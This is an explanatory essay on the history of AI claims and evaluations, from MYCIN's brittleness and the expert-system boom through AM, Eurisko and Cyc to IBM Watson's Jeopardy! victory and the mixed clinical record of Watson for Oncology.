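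McCarthy called expert systems brittle. A brittle system fails badly just outside its intended scope, usually without detecting that it has left that scope. MYCIN had one crude check, which returned "unrecognized response" if a user typed in a bacterium that was not on its list, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease. The cholera bacterium evidently passed this check, since MYCIN recommended a drug for it. The program had no way to detect that a bacterium on its list had come up in a case it was not built for.

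The good score is compatible with the cholera failure because the test contained no case of this kind. The test's questions also limited what the score measured. Yu and colleagues asked only which drugs to give, and one of their criteria was whether those drugs would work against the organism. Tetracycline for cholera would have met that criterion.

The same narrow test would have been less misleading as a measure of a human doctor. The medical student did far worse than MYCIN on meningitis, but would surely have known that a patient rapidly losing fluid needs more fluid.

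McCarthy did not think this made MYCIN useless. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. The harm brittleness does therefore depends on whether the user can spot a bad answer.

### Who claimed what during the boom

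The researchers who tested these programs had published many of the programs' limits by the early 1980s. Miller and colleagues noted in 1982 that nobody had successfully adapted a diagnostic program from a limited field to more general use. Businesses still invested heavily. Senator puts spending on expert systems at around $1 billion a year by 1985. IBM, Digital, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors developed systems for their own use.

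Senator lists five programs that led to this interest. R1 was in commercial use at Digital, DENDRAL worked out chemical structures, and PROSPECTOR helped to locate metal deposits. The other two, CADUCEUS and MYCIN, were medical. CADUCEUS was the planned successor to INTERNIST-I. MYCIN, according to McCarthy, had not gone into production use. So the interest came partly from systems that had done well in tests or demonstrations but not yet in practice.

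Senator holds researchers partly responsible for what followed, because they let their excitement override a careful analysis of what the technology could do. He mentions articles from 1985 and 1986 that implied AI scientists were scarce enough to choose among sponsors. This may have worked for a while, but he thinks it probably discouraged many future sponsors.

Companies such as Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp sold consulting services and expert system shells, which, like EMYCIN, came without knowledge of a subject. Senator does not quote their advertising, but the shells offered customers a way to build an expert system on almost any subject. Customers wanted finished systems for their own line of work, because collecting and encoding the knowledge was the main expense.

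Governments mainly made promises about future machines. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would carry out logical inference on many processors at once. The United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative the following year. Senator names both as major government research efforts of the period. The Japanese project produced working prototypes, but they did not displace ordinary computers. This is better described as a failed forecast than an overclaim, because the project's goals concerned machines that did not exist yet.

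The press could go further than the researchers did. George Johnson's magazine article *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) was about a program that had won a war-game tournament. Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program, had already published a much more modest account, in which he gave it less than half the credit for the win.

### Why the boom ended

By the late 1980s funding was shrinking, and the field entered a slump now called an AI winter. Senator gives several reasons, including brittleness, the cost of upkeep, cheaper general-purpose computers and a poor fit with people's actual work. These explain different parts of the decline.

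The hardware makers failed because cheaper computers became available. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and others sold workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. Their machines could not keep up with those of Sun and Apollo, which sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers. But cheaper computers should have helped expert systems by making them cheaper to run. Intellicorp, for instance, converted its expert-system shell to run on ordinary PCs. The failure of the Lisp machine companies is therefore weak evidence against expert systems.

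Brittleness does not explain the timing very well, since McCarthy was writing about it in 1984 and spending was still high a year later. It also didn't make every system useless. R1 drew many problem reports in its first year, but Digital had staff who could catch its mistakes, and the company kept it. Brittleness mattered most where nobody could catch such mistakes, and it undermined any claim that these programs were broadly competent.

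Upkeep probably did more to limit the spread of expert systems. Digital was willing to keep paying for changes to R1's rules because the program did a job the company needed on every order. A firm with a smaller problem would have had to do the same kind of upkeep for less benefit.

Expert systems also often fit poorly with real work, and not only in medicine. Senator gives the example of large companies where several people may handle the same airline reservation over several days. These people mostly need a good shared database, and an expert system that runs separately from it helps them little, however good its advice. Oracle and other database companies later built rule processing into their own products, where it was more useful.

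Expert systems appear to have found a smaller place than their promoters had hoped for, without disappearing. Senator counted words in the titles of papers at a conference that accepted only applications in actual use. In 1993, during the slump, five of its 16 papers had "expert" in the title and six had "knowledge". In the same period, expert systems vanished from paper titles at the main research conference. Titles are a crude measure, but researchers seem to have lost interest sooner than users did.

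Senator doesn't give figures for how many projects ended for each reason, so his account can't settle the matter. People who worked in the industry also seem to have seen the decline of expert systems as more than a technical failure. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) transcribes a session in which pioneers of the field discussed the reasons for that decline. Its headings include complexity and scalability, but at least as many concern leadership, mergers and market size.

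### AM and Eurisko: programs that found their own rules

Writing rules took so much work that a program that discovered its own would be very valuable. Lenat's AM, which appeared in 1976, had seemed to come close to this. It started with simple set concepts and about 240 heuristics for deciding what to explore, and it defined new mathematical concepts, many of them useful. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and used it as an example of a wider problem with research based on impressive-looking programs.

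Lenat himself came to think that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the language he had written it in. In *EURISKO* (1983), a paper about AM's successor, he explains that AM represented each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code and produced new concepts by making small changes to the code. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so the altered code often defined something mathematically interesting.

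For example, suppose a piece of code checks whether two lists are identical by comparing them item by item until both run out together. If we delete the comparison of items, the remaining code only checks that both lists run out together, which means they have the same length. That is a step towards the idea of number.

AM eventually stopped making progress because it could not find good new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Lenat thought he could fix this by letting the program explore heuristics just as it had explored mathematics. But when it made the same kinds of small change to the code for heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless or worse, because Lisp's structure did not closely match that of heuristics.

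In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded more broadly that the way a program represents its concepts plays a crucial part in what it can discover. They asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries. The question is a good one for AM because some of the credit for its concepts belongs to the people who designed Lisp, though an observer would naturally credit the program for all of them.

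For Eurisko, Lenat designed a new language that broke each heuristic into dozens of parts, such as its conditions and actions. Small changes to a heuristic then usually produced another meaningful rule. He reported results in eight areas, including mathematics, chip design and Lisp programming. The most famous was Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship involved about 50 design choices, and the rules ran to more than 100 pages, so nobody could check every possible fleet.

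Most players built about 20 large ships with huge guns, which the game's designers had calculated was the best approach. Eurisko ran simulated battles and arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Eurisko won the national tournament with this fleet in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game before the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

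The victory was a real achievement, but Lenat was frank about his own part in it. He had added 146 concepts about the game by hand. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours, and after every 12 hours or so he went through its results, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat saw little in this that would help anyone design a real navy. He thought the program's lack of common sense had been useful, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

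The second victory shows that some of what Eurisko had learned still worked after the rules changed. One heuristic that still worked was to choose designs nearly as extreme as the rules allowed. But this was transfer between two versions of the same game. Before Eurisko could work on a new subject, people had to supply the basic concepts, much as they had for GPS.

### Cyc

Lenat concluded that programs like these could not scale up without a large base of knowledge about the real world, and he set out to build one at MCC, a research company in Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented the project as a cure for brittleness and for the slow work of entering knowledge. When people's expertise does not cover a situation, they fall back on more general knowledge or an analogy with something else they know. Existing expert systems had nothing to fall back on. Lenat and his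 colleagues argued that a program with a broad knowledge base could use both, and that it would also be easier to teach because any new fact would resemble something already in it.

Lenat (1995) described Cyc as an expert system whose subject was all everyday objects and actions. One of its facts is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Writers rarely mention such facts because they assume everyone knows them.

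The 1985 paper shows how much of this knowledge even a short text can require. A reader who learns that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened will infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To infer this, a program needs to be told that people must be alive to react to an event, that they react only to events they know about, that news about famous people spreads, and that the two men were important rivals.

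Lenat and colleagues planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, together with the common sense needed to understand it, in roughly ten years. They estimated that entering the articles would take about 150 person-years at a rate of one paragraph per person per day. They planned to measure progress by how many new common-sense entries each article required. In 1985 each article required dozens, but they expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles once they had entered a few thousand articles.

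Another of their tests was to connect Cyc to existing expert systems and see whether those systems improved. This would have shown fairly directly whether Cyc fixed their brittleness. But they added that if the systems didn't improve, Cyc might not be big enough yet. That could well have been true, but it meant that a bad result didn't have to count against the idea while the knowledge base was still growing.

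MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready after 31 years. Liu's *Cyc*, a self-described obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is over 13 times the estimate for entering the encyclopedia, although the estimate did not cover the whole project. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, reprints a passage in which Liu recalls that Cyc was supposed to learn by reading and carry out scientific experiments on its own once it had enough knowledge. Lenat repeatedly predicted that this breakthrough was close, but it never came.

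Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. Cyc's supporters claimed far more for it than MYCIN's builders had claimed for their system, and offered far less evidence. MYCIN's builders had published enough data for others to check their claim.

Others have been kinder about Cyc. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called it a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but argued that machines still needed the common sense Lenat had tried to give them. Lenat was probably right that expert systems were brittle partly because they lacked everyday knowledge. His method of writing this knowledge down as rules has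 fared less well, since language models have learned much of it from ordinary text.

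## What did Watson's Jeopardy! victory show?

IBM's Watson also drew its knowledge from ordinary text, but it worked quite differently from today's language models. It searched a library of documents for possible answers to a question, then estimated how well the documents supported each one. In January 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best human *Jeopardy!* players ever. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the final scores as 77,147 for Watson, 24,000 for Jennings and 21,600 for Rutter.

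On *Jeopardy!*, a host reads general-knowledge clues to three competing players. Once the host has finished a clue, the first player to press a buzzer may respond. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other players a chance to answer. On a few special clues, players bet part of their score and must answer even if they are unsure.

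The televised match had only two games, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) had already warned that so few games could not properly measure how well Watson answered questions. The practice games are better evidence. Watson won 47 of 73 games (64%) against typical contestants and, after many improvements, 39 of 55 (71%) against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. The show's producers supplied the clues from episodes that had not yet aired, so IBM, unlike INTERNIST-I's builders, did not pick its own test cases. Watson was clearly an expert-level *Jeopardy!* player, although strong opponents beat it in more than a quarter of games.

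### From clue to buzzer

Watson ran on software that IBM called DeepQA, where QA stands for question answering. One clue it worked on was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Richard Nixon, whom President Gerald Ford pardoned.

DeepQA began by analysing the clue's grammar and looking for the words that stand for the answer. In this clue the word is "He", so the answer should be male. It then searched its library, which included encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. IBM had stored these in advance because Watson had no web access during a game. From the results DeepQA collected several hundred candidate answers, mostly names and document titles. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and if it was missing at this stage, no later step could recover it.

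Quick checks reduced the list to about 100 candidates. DeepQA then searched again for each candidate, adding it to the words of the clue. For Nixon, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence. One counted the important words shared by the clue and the sentence, and another looked for long matching stretches, such as the date. These two programs gave Ford almost the same score as Nixon, because both names appear in the same sentence. A third program compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence. It scored Nixon higher, because the answer had to be the person who was pardoned, and in the sentence Ford pardoned Nixon.

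Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources put Argentina ahead.

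DeepQA next merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". It then combined each answer's scores into a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the answer was right. It had learned how to combine the scores from past clues with known answers. For example, if candidates with a good grammatical match had usually been right, that score got more weight. DeepQA learned separate weightings for different kinds of clue, since evidence that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a puzzle.

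Finally, Watson had to decide whether to buzz. If a clue is worth *D* dollars and a player's confidence is *c*, answering it gains on average

*cD* − (1 − *c*)*D* = (2*c* − 1)*D*

This is positive when *c* is above 50%. The formula leaves out the opponents, so Watson also factored in the scores and the remaining clues. For example, a player with just under half the leader's score may need to attempt the last ordinary clue however unsure they are, because they are certain to lose otherwise.

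On a single processor, all this took two hours per clue. IBM spread the work over about 2,500 cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

### How much of Watson was hand-built?

Ferrucci and colleagues had good reason not to write down Watson's knowledge fact by fact, as people had for MYCIN. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they found 2,500 words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Watson did use existing databases, but it could answer fewer than 2% of clues just by looking up the answer in one.

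People did write the programs that searched for evidence and scored it. Many of these, such as the sentence parsers, were not specific to the quiz, so they do not count as hand-built in the sense used here. Others were written for *Jeopardy!* in particular. For example, IBM had to provide special processing for puzzle categories such as "Before and After", where two answers overlap to give something like "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". Puzzles make up only 2–3% of clues, but they usually fill a whole category of five, and getting all five wrong can lose a game.

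Watson's game strategy combined hand-written and learned parts. Tesauro and colleagues wrote a simulator of the game, with opponents whose habits they took from about 3,000 past episodes. A neural network then learned from millions of simulated games to estimate how good each position was, and Watson used these estimates to set its bets.

The people who tuned the system also contributed a great deal. A core team of about 20 researchers worked on DeepQA for three years before the 2010 article, and on the whole project for almost four. In those three years, they ran more than 5,500 experiments to test which changes helped. Each took about 2,000 hours of processor time, for a total of more than 1,250 years on one processor.

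David Gondek of IBM compared Watson's training to a person taking practice tests, according to Scientific American's *It's Your Virtual Assistant, Doc. Who Is Watson?*. The comparison works fairly well for exam technique, since Watson learned which evidence to trust. But when Watson kept failing on some type of clue, it could not invent a new way to gather evidence, so a researcher had to.

The team tracked its progress by measuring precision, the share of the clues Watson chose to answer that it got right. Precision means little without the share of clues attempted, because a system can raise its precision by answering only the easiest clues.

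| System | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

Between 2008 and 2010, DeepQA halved its rate of wrong answers without attempting fewer clues. The comparison with PIQUANT is less fair, because four people had developed PIQUANT over six years for a different test and IBM spent only four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged that more work would have raised its score.

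### What the quiz format contributed

*Jeopardy!* clues cover a huge range of subjects, but most pose the same kind of task. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), an article by members of the IBM team, explains that some document usually states both the answer and the evidence for it, so the main difficulty is finding that document and picking out the answer. IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host has to explain.

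The show had also been on the air for more than 25 years, which gave IBM a large supply of past clues with known answers. The team could train Watson on some and set aside thousands of others for testing. Few practical jobs come with so many examples that are so easy to grade.

Being able to skip clues helped Watson a lot. In 2010, it would have got a little over 67% of clues right if it had answered them all, but it reached 85% precision by answering only the 70% it was most confident about. Out of 100 clues, that means it got about 60 of the 70 it chose right, and would have got only about 8 of the other 30. Recognizing when not to answer is a useful ability, which MYCIN lacked when someone gave it a cholera patient. But Watson's confidence estimates were learned from quiz clues, so they might not be accurate for other kinds of question.

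Watson also had an advantage on the buzzer. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that a light comes on when players may buzz, and anyone who presses too early has to wait half a second before trying again. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two top-class human players all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 70% of the time. That left each human about 15%, whereas three equally fast players would have had 33% each.

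Speed matters so much because champions want to answer most of the clues. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best players in their records tried to buzz on 85.5% of clues and were right 91.5% of the time when they answered. Each could therefore have answered about 78 clues out of 100 correctly, compared with about 60 for Watson in 2010. Watson had improved by the time of the match, but it may well have known less than Jennings even though it scored more than three times as much.

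Betting and other tactics also affected how often Watson won. In simulated games with the same question-answering ability, it won 50% of the time using simple heuristics for these decisions and 70% using its optimised strategies.

### Moving Watson to other questions

Ferrucci and colleagues tested how well DeepQA worked outside Jeopardy! using questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search and question-answering systems. This was an early transfer test, which tries a system on a new kind of task and records how much human work it took to prepare the system.

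In 2008, DeepQA got more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues right but only about 35% of TREC questions. The team then spent a few weeks adding components from two older systems designed for TREC, and retrained the weights on TREC questions. Accuracy on TREC rose above 60%, while neither of the older systems had reached 50%. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy was 51% before adaptation and 67% after.

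The rise from 35% to 51% came before adaptation, and the team had spent most of those two years on *Jeopardy!*, so some of that work evidently helped with questions of another style. But TREC questions also ask for short facts, and in simpler language, so the new task was fairly similar to the old one.

Medicine was a bigger step, and IBM's researchers started with Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for trainee doctors run by the American College of Physicians. A typical question is to name the syndrome "characterized by joint pain, abdominal pain, palpable purpura, and a nephritic sediment". The answer is Henoch-Schönlein purpura, an inflammation of small blood vessels. This is very close to a *Jeopardy!* clue, with a short description and a single correct name.

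Slides by a medical collaborator on the project, available from NIST, the US standards agency, describe how the team adapted Watson for medicine. They loaded medical textbooks, journals and guidelines into the library, retrained the weights using sample questions from a collection of 5,000, and added programs to analyse medical language.

*Watson Turns Medic* (Gianchandani, 2012) quotes a New Scientist report that Watson then got around 50% of 188 unseen questions right. By Wilson's formula, that score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 43% to 57%. Measuring how much of the accuracy came from adaptation would require a comparison with the unadapted system, as in the TREC experiments.

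A result like this justified more research, and perhaps a claim that DeepQA could find many medical facts in textbooks, but not using Watson to diagnose or treat patients. Watson gave wrong answers, and the quiz left out much of a doctor's task because whoever wrote each question had already picked out the relevant findings. Real records are far messier. According to the slides, electronic records at the US Department of Veterans Affairs were full of misspellings, inconsistent abbreviations and copied text, and doctors could not search them for a word like "rash". Patients' problem lists sometimes contradicted themselves. The slides compare Watson to a medical student, for whom book knowledge alone is not enough.

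Even with a clear description of the patient, a diagnosis often requires several steps. Lally and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, low hemoglobin and red blood cells of normal size. Low hemoglobin indicates anemia, and the normal cell size narrows down the type. That type can result from a lack of erythropoietin, a hormone made by healthy kidneys, so she probably lacks it. No single document is likely to describe her case, so IBM built another system, WatsonPaths, which broke a case into smaller factual questions for Watson and combined the answers. WatsonPaths did better than Watson alone on multiple-choice questions for medical exams, which suggests that Watson's original method was poorly suited to such cases.

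IBM's researchers acknowledged that adapting Watson to a new field took a lot of work. In *AdaptWatson*, Ferrucci and Brown (2012) describe a cycle in which specialists in the field check Watson's answers, and researchers sort the mistakes into types and devise new algorithms for the types that matter most. They called this research the most expensive part of adaptation and hoped it would shrink as their stock of algorithms grew. Some years after the match, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the medical work was still slow and involved "much handcrafting". The article noted the irony that modern researchers looked down on INTERNIST-I while attempting something similar.

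### What IBM and others made of the win

Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that *Jeopardy!* did not cover every aspect of question answering, and claimed only that DeepQA was an effective architecture that others could extend. Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool*, a sceptical piece from the week after the broadcast, conceded that Watson's builders avoided saying it simulated human thought.

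Some of the people who wanted to use Watson in medicine were less careful. In March 2011, Chase, a collaborator at Columbia University, said that general practitioners know a little about many diseases and specialists know a lot about a few, but that Watson had "both, breadth and depth" and could look up anything (Medical Xpress, 2011). But having a document on every disease is a much weaker qualification than being able to apply it to a patient, and Jeopardy! tested only whether Watson could use documents to answer short questions.

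The following year, IBM's chief medical scientist, Kohn, said in MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) that the *Jeopardy!* version could "read and understand 200 million pages of text in three seconds". This was an overclaim, because IBM had processed and indexed the pages beforehand, and in those three seconds Watson searched the index and analysed the passages it found. It is doubtful that even this analysis amounted to understanding, and a quiz score could not settle that question.

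IBM also had plans for Watson outside medicine. Within days of the broadcast, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported talks with an electronics retailer about a version that would advise shoppers and give technical support. By 2012, IBM was exploring whether it could train Watson as a financial adviser. Each of these jobs would have needed its own documents, training examples and probably new algorithms, so the name "Watson" referred more to a set of tools for building such systems than to a single system that could already do all of these jobs. In this respect Watson resembled EMYCIN, though it could do more on its own.

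Critics could also underrate Watson. The day after the broadcast, The New Atlantis called it "essentially search engine technology" with some basic language processing added, and saw no remarkable innovation in its methods. Boloker (2011), in *Building Watson*, a set of IBM slides, instead contrasted a search engine, which returns documents, with an expert, who understands the question and weighs the evidence. "Understands" goes too far, but Boloker had a point about weighing evidence. Keyword matching could not distinguish Nixon from Ford, and simple search scores wrongly ranked Bolivia above Argentina. When Ferrucci and colleagues tried a system that used only text search, it also could barely distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

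The critics were right that Watson depended on search and that most of its techniques were already familiar. Its advance was to combine more than 100 of them and learn from examples how far to trust each one. The TREC results are the best evidence that this improved question answering, because DeepQA, after a few weeks of adaptation, beat older systems on the test they had been designed for.

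## What happened when Watson was sold for cancer care?

IBM worked on two large cancer projects that are easy to confuse. It developed the Oncology Expert Advisor with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, but that system never got past pilot tests. It also developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sold it to hospitals around the world. Most of the evidence about Watson's medical ability comes from Watson for Oncology, because the Houston project ended before other hospitals could try its software.

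### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

The partnership with MD Anderson began in 2012. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017), Watson was supposed to read a patient's symptoms, gene sequence and pathology reports, combine them with doctors' notes and journal articles, and help doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments. In a press release, MD Anderson (2013) said it was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer", starting with leukaemia. The system would also match patients to clinical trials and help researchers learn why some patients responded differently to a treatment.

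The release recalled Watson's *Jeopardy!* win and reported "a 240 percent improvement in system performance" since then. This presumably meant speed, because Watson had already answered about two-thirds of clues correctly, so its accuracy couldn't have more than tripled. The release also said that Watson could process information "similar to the way people think", which was an overclaim because neither a quiz win nor a prototype could show it.

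MD Anderson's contract with IBM was originally for $2.4 million, but the hospital ended up paying $39 million. It paid nearly $23 million more to the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was supposed to develop a business plan for any products that came out of the project.

The University of Texas System, which runs MD Anderson, then audited the project. The main complaints were about purchasing, and the audit's title, as given in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, begins *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*. Ars Technica reported that the hospital had awarded most of the contracts without competitive bids and had paid invoices whether or not it had received the services. Some fees were just below the level that required approval from the university's regents. Lynda Chin, who led the project, had classed it as research, so the hospital's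 IT department did not oversee it. She replied that the auditors had dismissed her expert opinion without justification, and that the IT leaders had never asked her to follow their procedures.

According to Forbes, as quoted by Best Practice AI, the project also switched from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never happened. Staff told the auditors that the lung cancer version had reached an accuracy near 90% in internal tests. But MD Anderson had changed its medical records software, and nobody had updated Watson to work with the new system. IBM withdrew its support in September 2016. MD Anderson said that it had put the project on hold when appropriate and would invite bids from other companies.

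MIT Technology Review blamed the failure mainly on struggles over management and funding. The audit supports that view. It examined purchasing, so the $62 million bill is not evidence that the software gave bad advice. But Chin also described technical problems. Her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to understand the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal which kinds of patient responded to which treatment. *Jeopardy!* had tested neither ability, because its clues were cleanly written and some document usually contained the answer.

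### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details into Watson for Oncology, and the program marked recommended treatments in green, treatments "for consideration" in orange and treatments it advised against in red. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for the program and related products.

The colours came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation that the health news site STAT published in September 2017, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers met three specialists, in surgery, radiation and drug treatment, to decide what Watson should recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients.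 Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but the radiation specialist pointed out that they lacked the evidence to know whether a treatment belonged in the green category. They had to choose a recommendation anyway, and went on to the next scenario.

STAT's reporters understood that later sessions would use the records of real patients. But STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described internal IBM slides from the summer of 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, or patients they had made up. The slides listed the number of cases for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

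Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the developers had started with real cases in 2014, but that IBM then decided synthetic cases would work better. Old records show how doctors treated patients at the time, and standards of care change quickly. Synthetic cases also let the trainers include a wider range of treatments than individual patients had received.

There were sensible reasons to train Watson on made-up cases. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that a presentation at one conference had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week. A system trained on old records would have learned some outdated treatments. But made-up patients have no outcomes, so Watson could learn from these cases only which treatments the doctors preferred, not which ones worked.

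Real patients also have combinations of problems that a case writer may not think of. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a patient in China who had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and kill the patient quickly. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Like MYCIN's advice on cholera, Watson's recommendation suited one disease but was dangerous for the patient.

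In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination for a patient with colon cancer because a blood test showed poor kidney function. The doctors suspected the problem was temporary, repeated the test a week later, and went ahead with the drugs when the result improved. More realistic training cases might have helped Watson with such patients, though neither example proves that the synthetic cases were at fault.

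### How much of the quiz champion was in it?

When Watson played *Jeopardy!*, it searched documents for possible answers and weighed the evidence for each. Watson for Oncology's recommendations came instead from how doctors had trained it. It searched the medical literature to provide background reading for each recommendation.

In *Journal Review*, a critique of a breast cancer study from Manipal Hospitals in India, Coiera (2018) checked the study's online appendix to see how Watson worked. Its input was a list of coded facts about each patient, which two trained cancer doctors had filled in by hand after reading the patient's records. The list apparently went into a statistical classifier, a program that learns from examples which label to give each input. Coiera suggested that people might have done the hard part, finding and interpreting the information, and left Watson the easier job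 of classifying it.

If so, the quiz victory was almost no evidence about the quality of Watson's treatment advice. *Jeopardy!* tested how well Watson found answers in text, and the cancer product used that ability mostly to find supporting articles. However, IBM told STAT that the product could also extract and summarise substantial text from patient records, although a clinician had to check the result.

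IBM also had very different material to learn from in the two tasks. It had decades of past clues with accepted answers for the quiz, while for ovarian cancer it had 106 imaginary patients. For many cancer patients there is no accepted answer, especially after the first treatment has failed.

The STAT investigation compared Watson for Oncology to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is unfair because nobody at Memorial Sloan Kettering stepped in when a hospital asked Watson for advice. Watson was closer to an expert system, since a few specialists supplied the knowledge and the program applied it to new cases.

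But MYCIN could at least print the rule it was using. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had. To support its advice, Watson cited a study of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and Kang could not find out why it had chosen the drug for a particular patient.

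### How often doctors agreed with it

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, or how often its recommendations matched those of a group of doctors, usually a tumour board (a panel of specialists who discuss difficult cases together). Most studies counted a case as agreement if the board's choice was anywhere on Watson's green or orange lists.

IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a blog post from 2017, said that Watson "agrees" with expert physicians around the world "in the vast majority of cases". These are some of the results from that period:

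| Hospital | Cancer | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India | Lung | 112 | 96.4% |
| Manipal, India | Rectal | 124 | 92.7% |
| Manipal, India | Colon | 126 | 81.0% |
| Gachon Gil, South Korea | High-risk colon | – | 73% |
| Gachon Gil, South Korea | Some gastric cancers | – | 49% |
| Rigshospitalet, Denmark | – | 31 | about 33% |

In its post, IBM included the Indian and Korean figures and attributed the low gastric cancer figure to differences in guidelines and available drugs. The post did not mention the Danish test.

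*Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes how doctors at Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen, tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. They fully agreed with its advice for about a third of the patients and partly agreed for another third. One doctor described the advice for the rest as "seriously flawed". The doctors and IBM's team attributed the disagreement to Watson's reliance on American guidelines and American studies, some of which the Danish doctors considered biased. The hospital decided not to buy Watson.

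With only 31 cases, the Danish figure is imprecise. If 10 of them matched, Wilson's formula gives a range of 19% to 50%. Even the top of that range is far below the results from Manipal, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference came partly from local medical practice. Concordance depends on the doctors as well as the program, so a hospital that treats patients as Memorial Sloan Kettering does will agree with Watson more often than one that doesn't.

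Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies of 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. They reported that doctors and Watson agreed in 82% of cases when both green and orange treatments counted as agreement, although their subtotals for early and advanced cancers imply 84%. When only green treatments counted, agreement fell to 53%. Agreement was lowest for gastric cancer, at 58% and 30% respectively. In the seven studies that gave a full breakdown, almost 10% of cases had doctors choosing a treatment that Watson had marked red, and another 6% had them choosing one it had not listed.

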